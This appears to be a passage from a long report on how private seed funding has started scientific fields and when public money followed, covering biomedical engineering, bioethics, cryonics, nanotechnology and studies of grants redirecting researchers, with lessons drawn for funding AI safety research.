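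In 1991 the committee decided to spend everything and close in 2006. A spend-down lets a foundation make much larger grants while it lasts. For example, a foundation with $400 million that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation can spend $20 million a year forever, or about $38.5 million a year for 15 years if it is willing to end with nothing. Whitaker raised its spending to $70 million a year, though it cannot have spent that much every year after 1991, because 14 years at that rate would exceed its total giving over its whole history.

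By the time it closed, the foundation had awarded $805 million, including more than $710 million for biomedical engineering. It gave research grants to nearly 1,500 faculty members to help them start academic careers, and fellowships to more than 400 graduate students. Its grants also helped universities raise the money for 13 new buildings. The number of biomedical engineering departments almost tripled in the foundation's last ten years, to about 75.

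The research grants helped young professors, who usually lacked the early results and record of past work that NIH reviewers wanted. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last grants in 2003 to study immune cells, told Bloom that NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund the work at that stage. Two years later he had results that he expected would convince NIH. Peter Ma, who works on scaffolds for cartilage, similarly described his grant as a bridge to NIH support.

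Departments gave the field longer-term support, because universities keep paying most of a department's costs after the grants end. The Whitaker Foundation could therefore close without eliminating the field's jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation had relied on existing biochemistry departments to keep supporting its grantees.

These figures do not show how many departments would have opened without Whitaker's money. Bloom's main sources were the foundation's communications director and its grantees, who all had reasons to speak well of it. Universities may also have opened departments because students wanted the courses or because federal grants seemed likely to follow. The case for Whitaker's influence is strongest for the individual researchers, who could say which other funders would have turned them down.

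### How biomedical engineering got a federal institute

Most NIH institutes and centres specialise in an organ or a disease, which suited a cancer biologist better than an engineer whose new detector might improve scans of either the breast or the leg. Ferenc Jolesz, who ran a large imaging programme at Harvard Medical School, said engineers had to "fake it" by claiming to work on a particular disorder. *New NIH Institute Seeks to Serve Physicists and Engineers in Medicine* (Physics Today, 2001) quotes him and describes how the engineers and radiologists obtained their own institute.

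Radiologists had wanted a federal institute for imaging research since the mid-1970s. In 1995 they founded the Academy of Radiology Research, an alliance of 24 societies whose only purpose was to lobby for one. The academy joined forces with the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering in 1999. In September 2000 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB). The Senate passed it on 15 December, and President Clinton signed it on 29 December.

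NIH's managers had not wanted the new institute. They generally expected new institutes to add bureaucracy and leave less money for research. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, argued for reorganising the whole agency. Other scientists said that politics had driven the decision and that NIH would have done better to support the imaging and engineering research already under way in its other institutes.

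The objectors had a point, because NIH was already spending more than $1 billion on grants for imaging and bioengineering in the 1999 financial year, about 14 times what Whitaker spent in a year at the rate Bloom reports. The law provided no money, and the president's first budget request for NIBIB was $40 million, to which NIH would add about $60 million in grants from other institutes. The lobbyists had won a separate budget and reviewers who would judge engineering on its own terms, but most of the existing grants stayed at other institutes.

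Whitaker's planned closure does not seem to have caused any of this. The radiologists began asking for an institute around the time the foundation was established, long before it decided to close. Physics Today mentions the closure only as a reason the new institute might matter more. The foundation may have helped indirectly by supporting many of the engineers who stood to gain from an institute, but the radiologists applied most of the early pressure.

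NIBIB's budget has since grown to $440.6 million for the 2026 financial year, more than the $300 million to $400 million the lobbyists originally asked for (not adjusted for inflation). At that rate, it spends as much in less than two years as Whitaker gave the field in three decades.

The president's budget request for the 2026 financial year would have merged NIH's 27 institutes and centres into eight and placed NIBIB under a new institute of general medical sciences, according to *CMS Updates ICD-10 Codes for Radiology NCDs*, a news page from the American College of Radiology. It would also have cut NIH's total budget by about $18 billion, or roughly 40 per cent. Congress kept NIBIB as a separate institute.

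The president has requested $408.4 million for NIBIB for the 2027 financial year, a cut of about 7 per cent. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, reports in its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) that a House committee rejected the cut in June and kept the budget at $440.6 million. The current Senate proposal would give NIH as a whole $500 million more, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026).

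Congress has not settled the matter. The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), a briefing from the radiology research lobby, says a temporary law funds the government only until 11 December. The radiologists won their institute 25 years ago, and their lobbyists still follow its budget closely.

### Oceanography and artificial intelligence

Before Weaver arrived, the Rockefeller Foundation favoured marine science over the other natural sciences. According to Kohler's figures, it spent $3.14 million on marine biology and oceanography between 1929 and 1932. This was more than a quarter of its spending on the natural sciences, and two and a half times what it gave to the rest of biology. The foundation paid for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, which opened in 1930 and soon had laboratories and a research ship.

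About ten years later, the US Navy was using sound to find submarines and needed to know how sound travels through seawater. It could turn to Woods Hole, where scientists already studied the sea's temperature and saltiness. Differences in either change the speed of sound and so bend its path. The navy kept paying for oceanography after the war, mainly through the Office of Naval Research, which Congress created in 1946. The foundation had not set out to help the navy, but the navy would have started with much less without the laboratories and ship the foundation had funded.

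The foundation committed much less to artificial intelligence. The officer who offered $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop explained that he and his colleagues found the subject hard to grasp and did not want to risk a substantial amount. Weaver, who still ran natural sciences at the foundation, was lukewarm about the proposal and left the decision to the officer. The foundation had already supported related work, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener's research on feedback in the human body, which contributed to his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

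Besides the foundation's support, the workshop also had support from IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND, which helped their own researchers attend. RAND was a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, so some military money was indirectly involved from the start. The larger sums came in 1963, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the Defense Department, began to fund a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the institute's artificial intelligence group. The agency, which was interested in computers for military command, soon supported groups at other universities.

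The Rockefeller Archive Center considers the foundation's early grants crucial to later advances in computing, which seems too strong for the Dartmouth workshop, at least. The workshop gave artificial intelligence its name and brought its leading researchers together, but several of them already had jobs with employers who wanted the research. They would probably have found another way to meet, perhaps a year or two later. By contrast, when Weaver offered physicists money to work on biology in 1933, nobody else was doing so on the same scale.

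### What brought in the public money

The four delays are only approximate, because public money rarely arrives on a single date.

| Field | Early foundation money | Large-scale or dedicated public money | Delay | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 1933 | Wartime medical contracts from 1941, civilian agencies by about 1950 | 8 years, then about 17 | War, followed by scientists' lobbying and promising results |
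| Biomedical engineering | 1976 | NIBIB created in December 2000, with its first full budget in the 2002 financial year | About 25 years | Lobbying |
| Oceanography | About 1930 | Navy contracts from about 1940 | About 10 years | War |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | Defense Department funding from 1963 | 7 years | Military demand for computing |

The delay before public funding would be much shorter for biomedical engineering if we counted the ordinary NIH grants that engineers won by tying their work to a disease. For molecular biology, it would be longer if we left out the wartime contracts, which mostly paid for urgent medical work rather than the questions that interested Weaver.

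Good results on their own did not bring in public money quickly. Rapid progress in molecular biology may have attracted government and industry, as the Rockefeller Archive Center thinks, but the war had already created the federal offices and habits that made such funding possible. The Defense Department began funding artificial intelligence before the field had many practical uses. The department had a purpose of its own that the research might serve, as did the navy. Looking back in 1976, Kohler thought that public support for science had mostly either served practical ends or lacked a clear vision.

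Donors cannot plan for a war, and in the one field where the armed forces were not the main early customer, researchers lobbied for decades to get a federal institute. Whitaker's fixed closing date did not shorten that wait. If the bill to create the institute had failed in the last weeks of the Clinton presidency, the foundation could have closed before one existed. The departments it had funded would have remained, and its former grantees could still have applied to the rest of NIH, so a failed bill would have hurt the field without destroying it.

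Donors also stayed much longer than the term "seed funding" suggests. The Rockefeller Foundation supported molecular biology for 18 years, and Whitaker supported biomedical engineering for 30. Only the Dartmouth grant was a single small payment, and it went to people that companies and the armed forces already wanted to support. A foundation that plans to leave after three or four years is counting on a much faster handover than any of these fields had.

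All four fields eventually received public money, so we cannot learn from them how often a foundation starts a field that no government takes up. Later public money also does not prove that a foundation's grants attracted it. Weaver's division made only a few small grants in earth science before the trustees ended them in 1934. The federal government was already active in geology by then, and after the war it funded earth science on a large scale even though the foundation had run no similar programme beforehand.

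## Fields whose growth depended on more than money

Muehlhauser studied cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two fields that stayed tiny despite decades of donor support. He compared them with bioethics and several political and legal movements that flourished. All had private money, but the successful ones usually also had help that no donor had arranged, such as a government commission that needed advice or a rival that had lost its credibility.

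### How Muehlhauser chose his cases

Muehlhauser wanted lessons that Open Philanthropy could apply to AI safety research. He collected possible cases from the organisation's earlier historical work, an almanac of American philanthropy and colleagues' suggestions. He then favoured fields that resembled AI safety research as he saw it in mid-2016, which makes his lessons more relevant. He also favoured fields with a history he could easily read about, which probably biases the sample towards fields that grew, because people write more books about them.

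He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories, but bioethics was the only field he examined fairly thoroughly. For the conservative legal movement, for example, he wanted to spend less than ten hours and mostly trusted one book that had impressed him. He warned that he was more likely to be wrong about the other fields than about bioethics. His explanations for the failure of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are therefore closer to hypotheses than findings, and other sources contradict some of the details.

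### How bioethicists took over medical ethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors largely decided for themselves what medical ethics required. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that most doctors saw as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full-time and came to call themselves bioethicists.

Many leading doctors did not want outsiders' help with medical ethics. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether a national commission should study the ethics of new medical technology. Christiaan Barnard, the South African surgeon who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told Mondale that such a commission would be "an insult to your doctors". Barnard's former teacher, Owen Wangensteen, could not see what theologians, lawyers or philosophers would contribute. Mondale kept reintroducing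 his proposal until it passed in 1973, and a national commission on research with human subjects began work the next year.

By then the newcomers had institutions of their own. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin had founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, individual donors and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Callahan expected to employ four or five people on less than $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s the center had a staff of 15 and a budget of nearly $1 million.

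The Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University started with a $1.35 million grant. According to a 1972 letter from the Kennedy Foundation, the institute was in full operation six months after the foundation announced the money. The foundation also sponsored a January course that fitted a full college course in medical ethics into 11 days. According to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*, Hastings stayed independent out of concern that a university would make it less interdisciplinary, while the Kennedy Institute set up professorships and a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophers. Dozens of centres followed over the next thirty years, almost all inside universities.

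The commission assigned Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, to write its best-known document, the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on people. Beauchamp was also writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with his colleague James Childress. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so there had been no market for a textbook by doctors. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one, and many teachers used Beauchamp and Childress's book, so a generation of doctors learned the subject in the bioethicists' terms.

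Muehlhauser's preferred explanation comes from the historian Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013). From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles privately. When commissions, courts and legislators needed authoritative answers, organised medicine had none, so they turned to bioethicists. Baker supports this by comparing the United States with Europe, where hospitals had the same disruptive technologies but medical associations had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated euthanasia rules with the legal authorities and did not involve bioethicists in any major decision.

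The comparison shows that new technology was not enough to produce a powerful new field, but it is weaker evidence about the role of money. Baker writes that American officials worked with private foundations to empower the newcomers, and if European bioethicists had fewer rich donors, that could explain part of the difference.

### What the money bought in bioethics

Muehlhauser's estimate of $10 million to $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s is hard to check. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of the field, knew of no research on how its funding had changed. A rough calculation makes the lower figure plausible. If the Hastings Center's budget rose steadily from nothing to $1 million over ten years, the center spent about $5 million. The Kennedy Institute's first grant brings the total to about $6.4 million, before counting programmes at Harvard, the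 University of Wisconsin and elsewhere.

Some of the early money for bioethics was public. The National Endowment for the Humanities was a major supporter, and NIH paid for an early study of the ethics of clinical research. Fox and Swazey thought it highly likely that bioethics "would have been stillborn" without its funders, by which they meant both foundations and federal agencies. Bioethics therefore does not fit the sequence in which donors start a field and government funding follows years later.

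Circumstances explain the demand for bioethicists better than the grants do. Mondale held his first hearings a year before the Hastings Center existed. He later became one of its first fellows, so the centre may have helped keep him interested, but it did not give him the idea. The grants better explain who met the demand and how quickly. Without the two centres, the 1974 commission would still have needed advisers and could have hired philosophers and theologians one at a time. But they would have had no shared library, journal or textbook, and probably much less influence on hospitals and medical schools. Muehlhauser thought the funders "got lucky" with the results.

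Funding and demand also affected what bioethicists studied. Callahan had wanted them to ask what the new biology would do to society as a whole, but they concentrated on clinical questions, such as how to improve consent forms. In 1974, the Hastings Center closed its journal for longer, more reflective work after only two volumes (Schütz 2023, *Strategic Ambiguity*). Callahan later said that the broader kind of bioethics had been "the harder one to get money for". Schütz thinks Callahan was partly responsible for the clinical focus, because he had advised bioethicists to begin with the problems that doctors and scientists believed they faced.

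According to Callahan, none of the large foundations that had supported the Hastings Center gave regular grants for bioethics after the 1980s, but by then the field had other support. In 1988 the organisation that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have an ethics committee or equivalent, which gave bioethicists a lasting role in hospitals. Some public money also followed the private grants. Bioethics Today's *They Came Around...to Giving a Contract to Georgetown's Kennedy Institute* celebrates an $8 million contract from the National Library of Medicine for the institute's library. A government can thus sustain a field by creating demand for its graduates as well as by funding its research.

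### Movements with other advantages

Muehlhauser's quicker studies include several movements whose donors were also lucky. Neoliberalism, which favours free markets and limited government, began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. Its leaders spent decades supporting sympathetic academics, and by 1980 it was the dominant economic outlook in the United States and Britain. But the combination of inflation and stagnation in the 1970s had discredited the main alternative. Muehlhauser thought the biggest reason for the movement's success might be that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread them. He doubted the same strategy would work as well for ideas without wealthy beneficiaries.

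Law and economics, the use of economic theory to analyse legal rules, had the advantage of easy problems. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled colleagues who studied family law for six weeks and then wrote articles that overturned it. He joked that he had won tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. The Olin Foundation and other conservative donors spent at least $4.45 million on the subject between 1985 and 1989. They funded professorships and centres for a method that already produced results, which is much less risky than funding the search for a new one.

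Foundations gave early funding to almost every American environmental organisation founded in the 1960s and early 1970s. Public opinion was also changing quickly. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to air and water pollution rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. That year, about 12,000 local events marked the first Earth Day, and major donors seem to have helped with very few of them.

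### Why cryobiologists turned against cryonics

Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. By the time of Muehlhauser's study, they had preserved only about 250 people in roughly fifty years. Muehlhauser thought scientists' doubts that cryonics can work might fully explain this, but suggested three other causes. Advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work. They were dismissive of cryobiologists, the scientists who study how cold affects living tissue. The cryobiologists then organised to keep them out.

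Muehlhauser's main source on the cryobiologists' campaign was *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991). Mike Darwin, a leading cryonicist, warned readers that he was writing as one of the "generals" in the conflict. His account is useful partly because it quotes letters and minutes, and partly because it does not entirely support Muehlhauser's version.

According to Darwin, cryobiologists and cryonicists began on fairly good terms. When a cryonics society in New York had to freeze its first patient without warning in 1968, its secretary telephoned Arthur Rowe, a cryobiologist, who gave him practical advice. Rowe later became known for repeating that believing in cryonics was like believing you could turn hamburger back into a cow. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted the society's money for his research on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. By about 1970, colleagues had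 pressed Karow and every other cryobiologist on the cryonicists' scientific advisory board to resign.

The conflict then spread to equipment, membership and publication. An anonymous manager at a manufacturer told Darwin that the president of the Society for Cryobiology had threatened a boycott unless the company stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists. In 1982 the society's members voted overwhelmingly for a rule that let its board exclude anyone who promoted freezing the dead in order to revive them. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (ciphergoth, 2010) reproduces a policy statement declaring that "cadaver freezing is not science". In 1985 the board refused to publish two summaries of cryonicists' experiments on cooling dogs, because publication "would be detrimental to the Society". The society dropped the membership rule in 2017, but in 2018 it still called cryonics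 an act of "speculation or hope, not science".

Darwin's account supports Muehlhauser's point about publicity. Cryonics attracted constant media attention, and David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs for transplant, complained that the press ignored his serious work in favour of "macabre lunacy". Muehlhauser's point about disparagement is weaker, because Darwin says that cryonicists criticised only mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only in the 1980s, after years of attacks. If he is right, their hostility was mostly a result of the quarrel, though he had an obvious reason to remember it that way.

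He also describes a cause that Muehlhauser did not emphasise, which is that cryonicists were already freezing people and charging for it. People with spinal injuries, by contrast, had formed groups in the 1970s to pay for research on repairing the spinal cord. Researchers gladly took their money, even though most doctors considered such repair impossible. Several cryobiologists said they would have no objection if cryonicists stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead.

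Seed money might have helped cryonics. Two of its founders believed that cryobiologists would have supported it, or at least kept quiet about it, if the movement had been rich enough to pay for their research. In 1974 a cryobiologist offered to test and improve the freezing methods, but the cryonicists could not afford his proposal. A few early grants might have kept some scientists friendly and funded research showing how much damage freezing did. They would not have made revival possible, and clear evidence of severe damage could have ended the movement sooner.

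### How nanotechnology money went to other research

In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines called assemblers would build objects by joining atoms in precise positions. He thought assemblers could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. His ideas reached a wide audience before much laboratory work existed, and they irritated many chemists. In December 2003, *Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange of letters in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told Drexler that such machines were impossible. Smalley also accused him of frightening the world with the idea that assemblers might escape and consume everything around them.

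Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law that allocated $3.7 billion to nanotechnology research and earmarked nothing for assemblers. President Clinton had launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, though Muehlhauser says that Bush created it in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts total federal spending at about $20.9 billion from fiscal year 2001 to fiscal year 2015. The historian W. Patrick McCray writes that federal agencies were already distributing almost $1 billion a year by 2004.

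Most of this money paid for chemistry and materials science. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic exploratory experiments that a national scientific review had called for in 2006. Another article in the journal argued that Congress had clearly wanted to fund at least some of this work, since senators had described the technology as building things atom by atom.

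Drexler saw this as relabelling. In *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003), he complained that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology". He had lost money and status to these scientists, but other evidence supports his view. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) mentions that researchers had been packaging their ideas to fit the "nano" prefix, though the trend had slowed by then.

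The budget figures are consistent with a mixture of old and new work. According to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), NSF counted $97 million of its spending as nanotechnology in the 2000 financial year, before the initiative had its first budget. The figure rose to $150 million in 2001, so about two-thirds of that year's total matched existing spending and the rest was an increase. NSF asked for $221 million for 2003.

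Drexler's supporters thought officials had excluded him deliberately. Chris Phoenix, who ran research at a small organisation that took assemblers seriously, made this complaint on the news site Nanotechnology Now. He said an earlier version of the 2003 law could have led to a study of what assemblers might do and when. A business lobbyist had defended the change by dismissing "futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that the scientists and officials behind the initiative feared that public alarm about his ideas would threaten their funding.

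They may also have been right to think that assemblers would not work. A government has no duty to fund an idea just because its inventor popularized the word "nanotechnology", and the research the government chose to fund has produced useful materials. Its refusal to fund exploratory experiments is harder to defend, since they would have cost little compared with a budget of $1 billion a year and could have helped settle whether assemblers were possible.

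Drexler had little control over what counted as nanotechnology once large sums were available, which matters to any donor hoping for follow-on public funding. A government could likewise announce a large AI safety programme and spend most of the money on making commercial chatbots more reliable. The budget would then be a poor measure of how much research it supported on systems that might act against their developers' intentions.

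### What case histories cannot show

Failed fields leave few records. Muehlhauser could study cryonics because its supporters persisted and kept their letters and newsletters for decades. If a foundation made three grants in a new subject in 1975 and nobody applied for a fourth, a historian would probably never hear of it.

Participants also write much of the history. They know what happened, but they have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. Callahan wrote an account of the Hastings Center's early years, and one of the standard histories of bioethics is by someone who helped write the Belmont Report. Muehlhauser's sources on geriatrics, the medical care of old people, included about 70 pages of an annual report from the John A. Hartford Foundation, which had spent $451 million on the field.

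A field's starting point can be chosen in hindsight. Many accounts trace nanotechnology to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959. An article in Caltech's magazine, which had printed the talk in 1960, examines how influential it really was. According to the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, which summarises McCray's research, Feynman's ideas attracted little attention until Drexler popularised them. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is not neutral. But the planners of the national programme had their own reason to prefer Feynman, because he was a Nobel laureate whom nobody associated with runaway machines.

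Outside events make it even harder to judge the effect of grants. Between 1969 and 1974, the two bioethics centres opened, newspapers revealed that government researchers in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the national commission began work. Any of these events could have made the others more effective.

Comparing failed fields with successful ones still narrows the possible explanations, because a condition that both shared cannot decide the outcome by itself. Bioethics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology all had private donors, so having donors was not enough. Publicity was not enough either, because cryonics had far more of it than cryobiology. Early publicity did not always prevent success. Popular books such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* helped the environmental movement, although a political movement needs public support more than a research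 field does.

A field could sometimes grow despite hostility from people in neighbouring fields. Many doctors resented bioethicists, much as cryobiologists resented cryonicists, but bioethicists could manage without the doctors' approval. They had their own journal, grants from funders outside medicine, and commissions and courts that wanted answers to ethical questions. Cryonicists wanted to publish in the cryobiologists' journal and needed equipment from a company that cryobiologists could threaten. Drexler needed federal money, and the chemists and materials scientists who doubted him had much more influence than he did over how agencies spent it.

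The failures have at least two possible explanations. The central claims of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have been wrong, or the fields may have depended too heavily on scientists they had antagonised. Muehlhauser's cases cannot separate these explanations, because each field had both problems. The second problem would matter more for AI safety research, which gets many of its recruits and reviewers from the wider field of machine learning and could not easily replace them after a quarrel.

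## Measured effects of grants on what researchers study

Economists have followed thousands of scientists to see whether grants change what they study. The results suggest that money alone rarely moves established scientists far from their earlier work, and that those who do move tend to drift back once the grant ends.

### Targeted calls at the National Institutes of Health

Most scientists who apply to NIH propose their own subject, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls partly to fund areas where the agency has no active grants, so the calls are a fairly close public counterpart to private seed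 funding.

Myers first needed a measure of how far each call lay from a scientist's past work. He used an algorithm built to suggest related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It gives every topic in a document a weight, multiplies each topic's weights in the two documents, and adds up the results:

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in document A × weight in document B)

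A topic's weight rises with how often it appears in the document and falls with the square root of how common it is in the literature. If two topics appear equally often in both documents but one is 100 times rarer in the literature, the rarer one adds 100 times as much to the similarity. A shared interest in Zika virus therefore counts for far more than one in patients.

Myers then paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have entered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. In his model, scientists apply when the money they can expect to win is worth more to them than the trouble of changing their research. Larger sums also attract more competitors, so the model would understate the appeal of money if it ignored competition. To correct for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying, then estimated the competition each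 one expected by adding up the chances of all the others.

Similarity between a grant's subject and a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply much more than the money on offer. In one version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in similarity raised the chance of applying by about 17 in 10,000, while the same relative increase in money raised it by 4 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was concentrated among scientists already closest to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

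Comparing the two effects, Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect four times the usual NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. This is a modest shift. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

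The price in dollars is less settled. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an early draft, in which the same change cost an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, only "a substantial amount of funding". In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers put the price of a 30 per cent change of direction at roughly $4 million, far more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. The $4 million is an expected value, so if one applicant in three wins, the grant has to be worth $12 million.

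Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were just as good, using differences in budgets across NIH. Panels of specialists in each scientific subject score the proposals, which then compete for the budget of a particular institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute has more money to spend. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

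Winners of targeted calls received 8 or 9 per cent more money than winners of ordinary grants in the same area and year, which Myers interprets as compensation for changing direction. In the published version of his paper, he concludes that the more productive scientists who enter these calls may more than make up for the extra cost. In the draft, he had judged the costs and benefits to be about equal.

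### What the price means for a small seed round

The 2015 round of AI safety grants awarded roughly $7 million, and the average grant was about $190,000. If every researcher had needed $4 million to change direction, the average grant would have covered less than 5 per cent of that amount. The whole round would have paid for fewer than two researchers to change direction, so it could not have started a field.

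But $4 million is the price for a typical scientist to switch subjects, and a seed funder can do without typical scientists. If 5,000 researchers are able to work on a subject, 4,900 might want $4 million to switch, while the other 100 already find it interesting and need only a salary and some equipment. A round of 37 grants could go entirely to those 100. Myers's data suggest that such people exist, because changes of 30 per cent were common even though hardly anyone received $4 million, so many scientists evidently had other reasons to move.

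Seed money must therefore work mainly by finding researchers who are already inclined to switch topics, and an open call is a cheap way to find them. The funder then risks paying for relabelled work or for researchers who would have switched without the grant.

The fading of the effect is a bigger problem for a donor who plans to leave early. If AI safety researchers behaved like Myers's biologists, a single round of grants would lose most of its influence within about five years, but public money took at least seven years to reach the four fields that governments took over. A donor would have to renew the grants or help the recipients find permanent jobs in the field.

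But findings from biomedical laboratories may not apply well to computer science. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a biologist who changes subject may need several new pieces. A machine learning researcher can often study deception in a model with the computers and programming skills they already have. The scientists in Myers's comparison of winners and losers were also well established. They applied around 2004 and had won their first major NIH grant in the mid-1990s, on average, so many had been specialising for a decade or more.

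These differences should make switching cheaper in computer science, but computer scientists can also earn a great deal at companies, and a safety grant has to compete with those salaries. The size of the switch also varies, since testing whether a chatbot lies is much closer to ordinary machine learning than developing a mathematical theory of how a machine should reason about itself. Even if each change of direction cost a tenth of Myers's figure, $7 million would have paid for only 17 or 18 of them, fewer than half the number of grants in the round.

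### Evidence from other targeted programmes

Later studies cover more countries and subjects, and they disagree about whether targeted grants change research more than ordinary ones do. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched scientists whose funder had chosen the theme with similar scientists who had proposed their own. Scientists with funder-chosen themes changed their research more during the grant, but both groups tended to return to their original interests after the grant ended.

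*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, reports no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than ordinary grants. Papers that credited a targeted grant did have a distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less. A funder that counts only the papers that acknowledge its money will therefore overestimate its influence.

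The most encouraging results for a seed funder come from energy research. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who had won grants from the US Department of Energy or NSF with matched scientists who had not. The winners' research moved closer to the subject of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists from other subjects, and smaller for general NSF calls. A funder may therefore redirect more research by inviting scientists from other subjects than by just announcing a topic.

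Matching can still overstate a grant's effect. If two scientists have identical publication records but only one has already decided to work on batteries, that scientist is more likely to apply for a battery grant, and the comparison will then count the earlier decision as an effect of the grant.

The independent Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran 21 targeted calls for proposals between 2011 and 2018 and funded 152 of the 1,234 applications. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) compared the text of each call with what scientists published before and after it. Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than similar scientists who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved just as quickly as the winners.

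Writing a proposal may have given the applicants new ideas and collaborators, which they kept even if they were not funded. If so, a call can draw many more researchers into a subject than it funds, and a young field should welcome a large number of applicants. Or the applicants may already have been moving towards the subject, in which case neither the call nor the money made much difference. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is correct. Some unsuccessful applicants may also have found money elsewhere, which is possible in Swedish engineering but was much harder in a subject like AI safety in 2015, when it had few funders.

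Myers's finding that winners did shift their research more than equally rated losers deserves more weight, because luck with budgets decided who won. Both his study and the British one found that the change was temporary. So a grant can probably redirect an established scientist for a few years, but the evidence that it does so permanently is weak.

### Reaching people before they specialise

Students have less to lose by switching fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their last degree. Many of these moves were between closely related fields, such as from electrical engineering to computer science, but some were between distant ones, such as from physics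 to sociology.

For applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average-sized change of field modestly lowered the chance of admission, by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 per cent. An undergraduate average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have about the same effect. Students who switched also took longer to graduate. At any given time, their rate of graduating was about 11 per cent lower than that of students who had stayed in their field. They published about as much as those students and were cited about as often.

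The admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a referee from the new field, although this result was not statistically reliable on the main measure of distance. If such references do reduce the penalty, a donor could help students switch by paying for summer projects with established AI safety researchers, who could then write their references.

These figures cannot be compared directly with Myers's $4 million, because Xiang and colleagues did not estimate how much money it takes to persuade a student. As a rough comparison, if a doctorate costs a hypothetical $100,000 a year for five years, $7 million would pay for 14 of them. A student who moves from general machine learning to AI safety also stays within computer science, so the penalty for changing disciplines may not apply. The drawback is that a donor who funded new doctoral students in 2015 would have waited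 until about 2020 for its first graduates.

### Grant size and length

Funders can also vary the terms of a grant, but realistic changes made little difference to professors' choices in a survey by Myers and Tham. They e-mailed about 132,000 professors at some 150 American universities and used answers from 4,175. Each professor considered a hypothetical grant with a randomly chosen size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and length, between 2 and 10 years. The professors then picked from a list of five changes the two most important ones that the grant would let them make.

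Myers and Tham estimate that going from the smallest grant to the largest raises the share of professors who would expand an existing project by about 8 percentage points and lowers the share who would try a new direction by about 5. Only the first effect remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of effects they had tested. The results give seed funders a weak reason to make many small grants.

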